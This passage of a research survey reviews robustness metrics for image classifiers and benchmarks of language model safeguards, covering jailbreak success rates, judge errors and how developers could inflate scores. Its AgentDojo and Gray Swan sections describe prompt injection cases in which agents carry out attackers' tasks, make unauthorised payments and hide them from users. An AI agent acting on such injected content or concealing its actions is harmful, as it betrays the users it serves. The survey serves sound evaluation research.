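This would be a certificate if anyone knew L, but finding it exactly is infeasible for a large network. Weng and colleagues measure the slope at random points near the picture, in 500 batches of 1,024, and keep the steepest slope from each batch. The steepest slope near the picture is probably a little steeper than any they found, so they estimate it with extreme value theory, which describes how the maximums of large batches are distributed. They fit a distribution with an upper limit to the 500 maximums and use that limit as L.

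The CLEVER paper compared its scores with the distances two attacks needed on 11 networks, four for CIFAR-10, four for handwritten digits and three for ImageNet. A true lower bound can never exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. The average score was usually below the average attack distance, but for one ImageNet network, the score exceeded the l2 distance found by Carlini-Wagner, a minimum-norm attack, on up to 25% of pictures.

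CLEVER also did not always rank the networks in the same order as the attack did. Rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. For the average untargeted l2 results, it is 0.8 across the four CIFAR-10 networks and 0.4 across the four digit networks. Both figures are imprecise because each is based on only four networks.

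### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argues that CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace. His counterexample is a staircase function that rounds the input before it reaches the model, which flattens the slope as in the camera example. The function is flat at all the random points CLEVER samples, so the model gets the highest possible score even though its robustness has barely changed.

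Weng and colleagues' theory doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one ten-millionth of the camera's brightness range, 512,000 random points will miss all of them about 95% of the time. If one point did land on a ramp, the estimate of L would be enormous and the score close to zero. The tester couldn't learn from either result that the true distance is about 3.

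Numerical rounding can also flatten slopes unintentionally, and CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened. Goodfellow concludes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound."

CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the score is meant for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can ignore the staircase when computing slopes, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend's purifier. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network with 100 pictures and found that neither of two defences raised the score. Against the easiest target class, the average was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with coarser colour values and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

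The reply answers the staircase example but not the objection about silent failures. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows what is hiding the slopes may be able to correct for it. Correcting for it takes the same knowledge of the defence as designing an adaptive attack. A tester without that knowledge cannot use the CLEVER score to tell a robust model from one whose slopes are hidden.

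### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use a generative model, which produces new pictures similar to its training data, to create the test set. They run the classifier once on each generated picture and calculate

√(π/2) × (probability of the correct class − highest other probability)

with zero for a picture the classifier gets wrong. The GREAT Score is the average, normally over 500 pictures. If the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the picture scores about 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.63. The method needs only the model's outputs, so Li and colleagues could also apply it to six commercial face analysis services.

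The GREAT Score paper presents its score as a guaranteed lower bound on the average l2 change needed to fool the classifier, but this can't be true in general. As with the adversarial hypervolume, a developer could raise the score by scaling up the model's class scores. Enough scaling would give a network with 80% clean accuracy a GREAT Score of about 1.0, however fragile it was. Yet the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled one of Weng and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks with an average change of about 0.2. The proof relies on a result about shifting the generator's random inputs, whereas an attacker changes the finished picture.

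Li and colleagues compared the GREAT Score with RobustBench's l2 ranking of 17 defended CIFAR-10 models and found a rank correlation of 0.66. Two models with similar robust accuracy scored very differently. The one with 74.50% scored 0.124, while the one with 72.91% scored 0.569. For five ImageNet models the correlation was 0.8, though RobustBench ranks those under l∞ and the GREAT Score concerns l2.

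The correlation on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.90 after calibration, which adjusts how the model's scores become probabilities. But Li and colleagues chose the adjustment that agreed best with distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same models, so the calibrated score depends on an attack. The correlation also depends heavily on the form of the output. With softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the best correlation they found was −0.50, so models with higher scores tended to be less robust.

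### RDI

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, look at how tightly a model groups inputs that it puts in the same class. Near the end of its calculation, a classifier represents each input as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) uses two distances between these vectors:

- The within-class distance is the average distance from an input's vector to the centre of its predicted class.
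- The between-class distance is the average distance from a class centre to the centre of all the classes.

RDI = (between − within) / the larger of the two

If the between-class distance is 10 and the within-class distance is 4, RDI is 0.6. Inputs in tight, well-separated groups should be further from the boundary with another class. However, RDI uses distances between feature vectors, and a tiny change to a picture can move its feature vector a long way.

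Song and colleagues tested 31 image classifiers across five datasets, as well as five speech classifiers. Within every dataset, RDI ranked the models in the same order as their average accuracy under attack. It took an average of 4.4 seconds per model, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

The agreement is striking, but the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a colour value by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the permitted 0.1. The models in the main comparison were undefended, yet they kept between 9% and 25% average accuracy at a budget of more than 25/255, whereas RobustBench's undefended model has 0% at only 8/255. RDI may therefore have predicted which undefended models would keep the most accuracy under a weak attack. Song and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised RDI for almost every model, which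 is better evidence, but they don't show that RDI can rank defended models.

### What happens when a developer aims for a high score?

| Score | Comparison | Models | Agreement | What can raise it without adding robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Distances found by attacks | 11 | Rank correlation of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on digits | Rounding the input |
| GREAT Score | RobustBench ranking | 22 | 0.66 on CIFAR-10, or 0.90 after calibration; 0.8 on ImageNet | Multiplying the class scores, with softmax outputs |
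| RDI | Accuracy under attack | 36 | Same order within each dataset | Moving feature vectors to their class centres |

A developer could easily make the change in the last row by replacing each feature vector with the centre of its predicted class and attaching the predicted label to that centre. Every decision would stay the same, but the within-class distance would drop to zero and RDI would rise to 1, its maximum.

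The developers of the models in these comparisons weren't trying to raise the score being tested. Its agreement with attacks on those models is therefore weak evidence about a defence whose developer is trying to raise it. Song and colleagues suggest using RDI directly in training, which would reward a model for tight groups whether or not they made it more robust. Developers could optimise for the ACR too, but each certificate behind it remained valid, whereas a high RDI or GREAT Score comes with no such guarantee.

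A more demanding test would apply these scores to defences that once looked strong and later failed, such as the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke. A useful score should rank them low without help from someone who knows how each one failed. CLEVER's developers came closest when they tested the method on colour reduction and JPEG compression, but they specified how it should handle both.

The time saved also matters less to a deployer than to a researcher. In Li and colleagues' study, AutoAttack took about 61 seconds per picture on the largest models, compared with less than 0.04 seconds for the GREAT Score. At that rate, running AutoAttack on 500 pictures takes about eight and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. A developer choosing among hundreds of versions of a model may need something faster, but a deployer comparing two or three finished defences has time to run the attack.

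## Do benchmark attacks resemble those a deployed system meets?

AutoAttack simulates an attacker who has a full copy of the model and makes small changes to an image someone else chose. Few known attackers work this way, so some researchers doubt that a good RobustBench score means a deployed system is safer.

### What real attackers can change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real systems whose attackers would have to keep to changes that nobody could notice. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

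| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with unnoticeable changes | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input that does a certain job | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

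Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that assumed an attacker who receives a random test picture and must keep the change within a norm limit. Attackers of deployed systems can have more freedom. People who stream a boxing match illegally may crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original.

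A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it can change the colour values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255.

Many papers justified their work with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

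### Evidence from industry

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep learning system that detects fake websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

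Such tricks can be very simple. Some detectors use a page's logo to identify the brand it imitates, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports that deleting the logo is enough to defeat them.

This evidence doesn't rule out gradient attacks. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector was unsure about, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. The data are from 2022, and AI agents like those tested in AutoAdvExBench could let people without expertise run gradient attacks.

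A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The filter also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily learn from each attempt. An attack like Square, which may need thousands of queries for one picture, would be much harder to run against this filter than against a model on its own. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also criticise research that studies models in isolation in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.

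Human skill can also replace computation. In the 2021 MLSEC contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

### Are AutoAttack's pictures too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, criticise RobustBench's usual budget of 8/255 for a different reason. They argue that a simple detector can catch almost every picture AutoAttack produces at that budget. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break a picture down into wave patterns of different frequencies, and learns from examples how the strengths of these patterns differ between clean and attacked pictures.

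They ran AutoAttack on an undefended WideResNet and counted an attack as successful only if it also escaped the detector:

success with detector = attack success rate × share of attacked pictures the detector misses

| Budget | CIFAR-10, no detector | CIFAR-10, with detector | Small ImageNet pictures, no detector | Small ImageNet pictures, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 11.0% |
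| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 99.95% | 27.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% | 100% | 45.7% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% | 99.7% | 48.8% |

The ImageNet pictures in the table are 32 pixels square. At 8/255, the attack success rate with the detector was 11.0% on these pictures, 4.3% on pictures 64 pixels square and 0.7% on pictures 128 pixels square. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small pictures may not carry over to larger ones.

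But the table also shows how an attacker could respond. On ImageNet, AutoAttack fooled the undefended model almost every time at 1/255, and the detector missed about half of the attacked pictures, which is no better than guessing. A second detector, which also used the model's internal values, missed only 6.3% of them. The first detector did about as badly on CIFAR-10 against two minimum-norm attacks, missing 53% of the DeepFool pictures and 43% of the Carlini-Wagner ones.

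False alarms are another problem. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, these scores imply that the first detector flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and at least a third of clean ImageNet pictures at 8/255, which is too many for most services to reject.

Lorenz and colleagues also didn't adapt AutoAttack to the detector. As Gilmer and colleagues explain, a lot depends on whether the attacker or the defender chooses a method first. If attackers never change their method, the defender can collect examples and train a detector on them, but attackers who know about the detector can look for images that fool both it and the classifier. Many published detectors have failed this way, including the one that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

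### Why a model should still pass the simple test

Carlini and colleagues justify small-norm tests by arguing that a defence which fails them will almost certainly fail harder ones. This argument is strongest when the real attacker can do everything the simulated one can. Someone sending phishing pages has more freedom to change the input but can't compute the model's gradients. A detector might fail under AutoAttack and still stop most phishers, because they would never find the perturbations that AutoAttack finds. For attackers like these, the value of a RobustBench score depends on whether it predicts the results of other attacks.

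### Does a RobustBench rank predict black-box robustness?

Djilani and colleagues ran 14 black-box attacks on nine of RobustBench's ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and the leaderboard's perturbation budget of 4/255. The attacks query the target, build perturbations on substitute models, or do both. In a preliminary test of 13 of the attacks, 11 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 more than 40% of the time. After the same network had ordinary adversarial training, all 13 succeeded less than 17% of the time.

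This table gives the success rates of two attacks on seven of the nine models. TREMBA uses both queries and substitute models.

| Model | Robust accuracy on RobustBench | Square | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 8.65% | 1.25% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 8.56% | 1.47% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 8.71% | 1.14% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 8.90% | 1.34% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 15.09% | 3.22% |
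| ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 16.05% | 3.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.32% | 20.58% | 4.06% |

The top four models on RobustBench are more robust than the bottom three under both attacks. For Square, this is partly to be expected, because Square is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses. Among the top four, a model that leads by almost four points on RobustBench is not clearly more robust to either attack.

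One model did much worse against the black-box attacks than its rank suggests. It combines a defended network with an undefended one, and its robust accuracy of 58.50% is the second highest of the nine, but seven of the attacks worked better on it than on models with ordinary adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that perturbations built on undefended substitute models also fool its undefended network.

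The choice of substitute matters for the other models too. When the attacker switched from undefended substitutes to robust ones, the BASES attack's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Anyone can download robust substitutes from RobustBench's model zoo, so a supplier's black-box test should include them.

### Does it predict robustness to other kinds of change?

All the attacks in that study kept to the same l∞ limit. MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, includes attacks under three norms, as well as colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic warping, two attacks on the compressed JPEG form of a picture, and changes limited by a measure of how different two pictures look to people.

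Its competitiveness ratio divides a defence's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained against that attack. The highest average ratio among the 16 defences was 67.8%, for a model trained on three norms. A model trained only on l2 attacks reached 65.4%, so training against one kind of change gives some protection against others.

The defence with the best worst-case ratio scored only 3.3%, so even it failed almost completely against at least one attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist, and no defence had a ratio above 38.5% for elastic warping.

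Some methods that raise RobustBench scores didn't help here. In a separate experiment, networks with 18 or 34 layers generally had better ratios than those with 50 or 101. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, designed a benchmark called ImageNet-UA around attacks that the defence hasn't seen in training. It has six: l1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. The attacker optimises the fog and snow to cause mistakes, unlike the random weather in RobustBench's corruption tracks. For each attack, the score is

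100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack)

If a model's accuracies add up to 180 and the best ones to 360, it scores 50. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes, and this table shows some of the results:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Score against l∞ attacks | Score against the six unseen attacks |
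|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l∞, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l∞, up to 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l∞, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l∞, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, up to about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Someone choosing by the l∞ score would pick the model trained at 16/255, which does much worse against unseen attacks than the l2 model. However, the l∞ and unseen-attack scores rise together in models trained at up to 4/255, which is RobustBench's ImageNet budget. Only in models trained for larger changes does the unseen-attack score fall as the l∞ score rises, and some of that fall may come from their lower clean accuracy.

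Training on l2 attacks substantially improved the results for every unseen attack except fog, and the adversarially trained models mentioned earlier also did worse than an undefended one in ordinary heavy fog. AugMix, a training method that mixes random alterations of each picture and uses no attacks, raised a ResNet-50's score from 15.8 to 28.6 for fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 for snow, and slightly improved clean accuracy. A deployer worried mainly about weather may benefit more from a method like AugMix than from a defence that ranks high on the l∞ leaderboard.

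These benchmarks are a poor guide to stickers and printed patches. Neither Dai and colleagues' nine attack types nor Kang and colleagues' six include a patch, though Dai and colleagues mention patches as something a defender might fail to foresee. Broad tests also take a lot of computation. A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, but its ImageNet evaluation used only eight, at three strengths each, according to *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024).

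### Swapping words

Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. An attacker might instead replace "film" with "movie" or misspell a word, hoping to change the classifier's answer without changing what a reader understands.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested eight defences, including one of their own, on six datasets. They used two attacks that see only the model's outputs: TextFooler, which swaps words, and TextBugger, which can also alter characters. These are the accuracies of DeBERTa, a language model used here as a classifier, at telling positive film reviews from negative ones:

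| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 8.6% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 94.7% | 8.7% | 38.9% |
| Label smoothing | 95.2% | 22.2% | 54.5% |
| TTSO++ (Wang and Lin's method) | 95.6% | 56.1% | 66.2% |

Adversarial training, the basis of nearly every leading image defence, made almost no difference. When applied to text, it perturbs the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words, and the perturbed lists may not correspond to any real words.

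The success of TTSO++ needs more testing. The defence adjusts the model's confidence during training, and TextFooler uses that confidence to choose which words to replace. Wang and Lin themselves warn that a badly calibrated model can look robust because its confidence scores don't show which changes help the attack. They ran both attacks, which date from before 2021, with default settings and didn't adapt them to the defence.

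### Changes that cannot exist

A norm limit makes even less sense for records in a table. Suppose a network monitor codes a connection's protocol with three numbers: 1, 0, 0 for TCP, 0, 1, 0 for UDP and 0, 0, 1 for ICMP. In a test with an l∞ limit of 0.03, an attacker can change TCP's code to 0.97, 0.03, 0, which no real connection could have. The test excludes a switch from TCP to UDP, which a real attacker could make, because it changes two of the numbers by 1.

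*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) adds rules to keep attacks from producing unrealistic data. After each attack, its tool, AURORA, rounds values that must be whole numbers and sets exactly one entry in each category to 1. It also gives implausible changes less weight in its robustness score. Other rules depend on the dataset. In network records, for example, columns are often closely related, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others.

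Attackers of network monitors also have less access than AutoAttack assumes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that they normally can't see the model's gradients or query it, and that simple changes made blindly are the more practical threat.

Malware has to keep working after an attacker changes it, but the attacker can still rewrite or encrypt most of the program. Gilmer and colleagues criticise malware defences that assume an attacker will make only a few changes to the features the detector measures, because a real attacker has no reason to respect such a limit.

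### The attacker in each test

The last row describes the phishing contest, for comparison with the benchmarks.

| Test | Goal | Knowledge | Permitted change | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, attack tracks | Any wrong label | The whole model | Fixed l∞ or l2 budget | Up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per picture with AutoAttack |
| RobustBlack, by Djilani and colleagues | Any change of label | The model's outputs, substitute models or both | l∞, 4/255 in the main tests | Steps or queries set for each attack |
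| MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues | Any wrong label | The whole model | Nine types of change at 20 strengths | Automated attacks, without adaptation to each defence |
| ImageNet-UA, by Kang and colleagues | A randomly chosen wrong label | The whole model | Six types of change at six strengths | 200 steps per attack |
| Text benchmark, by Wang and Lin | Any wrong label | The model's outputs | Replaced words and altered characters | Averages of about 12 to 385 queries per text |
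| AURORA, by Silva and colleagues | Any wrong label or a chosen one | The model's outputs for four of five attacks | Changes that follow the rules for each column | Varies by attack; the tool reports the time taken |
| MLSEC phishing contest, 2021 | A phishing page that passes as harmless | The detector's outputs | Changes to the web page | Human expertise, with 320 queries for the winners |

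## What do benchmarks of language model safeguards measure?

Benchmarks of language model safeguards usually report an attack success rate (ASR), because robust accuracy doesn't carry over to chatbots. Text has no agreed perturbation size, and a reply has no label to check it against. Somebody has to judge whether the reply was harmful, and people disagree about what counts as harmful.

### How an attack success rate is produced

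To measure an ASR, a tester needs a set of harmful requests, attacks to apply to them, a number of tries and a judge that decides which replies count as successes. Changing any of these can change the ASR, even if the model stays the same.

Some of the requests in a benchmark may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study reported success rates of 31% to 52% for the 160 requests without any attack, which may reflect the choice of requests more than the safety of the models. *ClearHarm*, a newer set of requests, was a response to the same problem. Many older sets treat medical advice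 as harmful, for example, though developers may want their models to give it.

The choice of attacks also affects the overall ASR. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the most effective category of attack got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while four other categories averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%. A tester could raise the overall ASR just by including more attacks from the most effective category.

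### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

These three benchmarks date from 2024. HarmBench compares automated attacks and counts an attack as successful if a specialised classifier labels the reply harmful. About half of its 400 prompts are direct requests for something harmful, a quarter put the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter are requests for copyrighted text.

HarmBench is also part of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced the leaderboard in *HELM Safety*, they listed full HarmBench results from developers or the benchmark's creators for only three of 24 models. By June 2026 it covered 81 models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the leaderboard's results in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, counting a reply as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score. The average pass rate was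 67% on HarmBench and between 92% and 94% on three other sets of harmful requests. Those three are saturated, meaning nearly every model passes nearly every item, so they hardly distinguish these models. The 67% doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because the models receive the harmful requests without an added attack.

JailbreakBench uses a fixed set of requests and standard threat models, and a language model classifies each reply as safe or unsafe. Its creators publish the attack prompts so others can repeat the tests. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train on published prompts, which raises scores without making models more robust in general. AIMS's *JailbreakBench*, a page in a Stanford laboratory's database of test results, lists this benchmark as saturated too.

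StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the model refused, so a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful scores low. For example, a model asked how to pick a certain lock might reply only that locks have pins and that patience is important. A test that counts every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack would count this one, even though it wouldn't help anyone pick the lock.

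Newer tests better show how current models fare under attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges call the reply harmful. Across the two attack families used on all three models in the study, the attack success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. These are shares of attempts, so a request attacked in several ways counts several times.

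### AgentDojo and prompt injection

AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests prompt injection against AI agents that use tools. The attacker controls some of the material the agent reads and succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. A program can often check this without judging the wording of a reply, for instance by looking for a payment in a simulated bank account.

Even so, testers have to decide how much of an attack must work for it to count as a success. WASP, a similar benchmark for web agents, separately records whether the attack diverted the agent and whether the attacker got the final result. In the earlier toaster example, the attack would succeed only at diversion if the hidden text made the shopping assistant abandon its comparison but the assistant never recommended the seller's toaster.

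Gray Swan, an AI security company, used a stricter rule in a prompt injection competition, counting an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. If an agent made an unauthorised payment and then told the user, that would count as a failure of the defence in AgentDojo but not in this competition. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

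### The MLCommons benchmark and its Resilience Gap

A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, assumes an attacker who sends only one message and sees only the reply. It has 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. Testers send the model each request unaltered, then again after applying known attacks. MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it uses.

Automated judges give each reply two scores from 0 to 2. One measures how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. A reply counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either, except in the privacy and sexual content categories, where only the practical help score counts. For example, a reply that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is unsafe.

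The benchmark's main measure of robustness is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of safe replies fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

A smaller gap doesn't mean a safer model. If an attack lowers one model's safety score from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 55%, the second has half the gap but is less safe both before and after the attack. A model that helps with every harmful request and a model that refuses everything both have a gap of zero.

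The benchmark's own results include a similar case:

| Category | Unsafe replies, plain requests | Unsafe replies, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The models were about equally unsafe in both categories under attack, but the gaps differ by almost 18 points because the rates of unsafe replies without an attack were so different. Those baseline rates are also imprecise, since 1.56% is three unsafe replies out of 192 (24 requests per category to each of eight models).

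Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may not have understood the altered request, that the judge may have missed harm in a disguised reply, or that the model may have recognised the style of the attack and refused. A model that refuses because of style may also refuse harmless requests written in that style.

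The share of unsafe replies under attack is more useful to a deployer than the gap. MLCommons bases its grades on that share, divided by the share for a reference model. The gap is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much of the problem comes from the attacks.

The gap also can't be compared between versions of the benchmark. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported an average gap of 19.81 points for 39 text models in version 0.5. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed in version 1.0, so the fall to 7.57 isn't evidence that models have improved. The three smallest models in version 1.0 still had an average gap of about 21 points.

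### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for new models. Two of its benchmarks test safeguards against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacker may use a single message or a longer conversation, and the score is the chance that the safeguards break within one attempt. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and uses public competitions to collect new attacks. These are the latest results on the two benchmarks, from reports dated November 17 and 18, 2026:

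| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also sells software that blocks attacks on AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the threat looks.

The six benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Attacker | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Automated attacks on fixed requests | A classifier labels the reply harmful |
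| JailbreakBench | Defined by standard threat models | A language model labels the reply unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | Jailbreaks applied to harmful requests | A graded score for replies that are specific and convincing |
| AgentDojo | Controls some of what an agent reads | The agent carries out the attacker's task |
| MLCommons v1.0 | Sends one message, using known attacks | The reply scores 2 for acceptance or practical help |
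| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Sends one or more messages, using attacks that include some from competitions | The safeguards break within one attempt |

### What happens when the attacker tries again?

If tries are independent, a 2% chance of success per try gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.02)^100, or about 87%, of at least one success in 100 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on the chemical benchmark would give about 76%.

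Real tries aren't independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. An average of 2% per try could arise in very different ways:

| Chance of success per try | Requests answered at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 87% |
| 4% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 49% |
| 100% for one request in fifty, zero for the rest | 2% |

An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 87%, because the chance of success would rise with each try. A deployer can't tell from the 2% alone which case applies, so they should ask for results after different numbers of tries.

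Success rates also differ between attackers. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, about 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26%, ever succeeded, with an average of 133 breaks each. Some participants may have sent only a few messages, but the average rate per message may still greatly underestimate the danger from a skilled attacker.

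Retries can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests mentioned earlier to an old model, Llama 2 7B, without any attack. They set the model to vary its replies a lot and tried each request 50 times. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge, and most of the others scored below 60%. Anyone who reports an ASR over many tries should also report how often the plain request succeeds in the same number of tries.

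### How the judge's mistakes change the score

If a judge recognises a share h of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the average measured ASR is

measured ASR = h × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

Maple and colleagues compared MLCommons' judge with human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would have a measured attack success rate of 37.9%. The benchmark's measured rate was only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the human-labelled sample, perhaps because the sample contained more difficult replies. This means readers can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's scores.

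The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but a single person labelled each of the remaining 819.

Judge errors can reverse a ranking when the error rates differ between models. Suppose the true ASR is 5% for model A and 8% for model B. The judge flags every harmful reply, but also flags 6% of A's safe replies and 1% of B's. The measured ASR is then 10.7% for A and 8.9% for B, so the safer model looks worse. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's typical safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A supplier should therefore report the judge's error rates for each model, since an overall accuracy figure can hide such differences.

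A judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) compared two rules for counting an attack as successful, one requiring a single harmful verdict and the other requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the most successful attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, but the test used only ten requests.

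Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five agreeing verdicts to get an unbiased attack success rate (ASR). But a strict rule can bias the ASR downwards by missing harmful replies. A judge that recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Requiring four votes out of five, as in the study of Claude models, causes a milder undercount. If the judges made independent mistakes and each was right 80% of the time, the panel would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of safe replies but confirm only 74% of harmful ones.

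### When can two success rates be compared?

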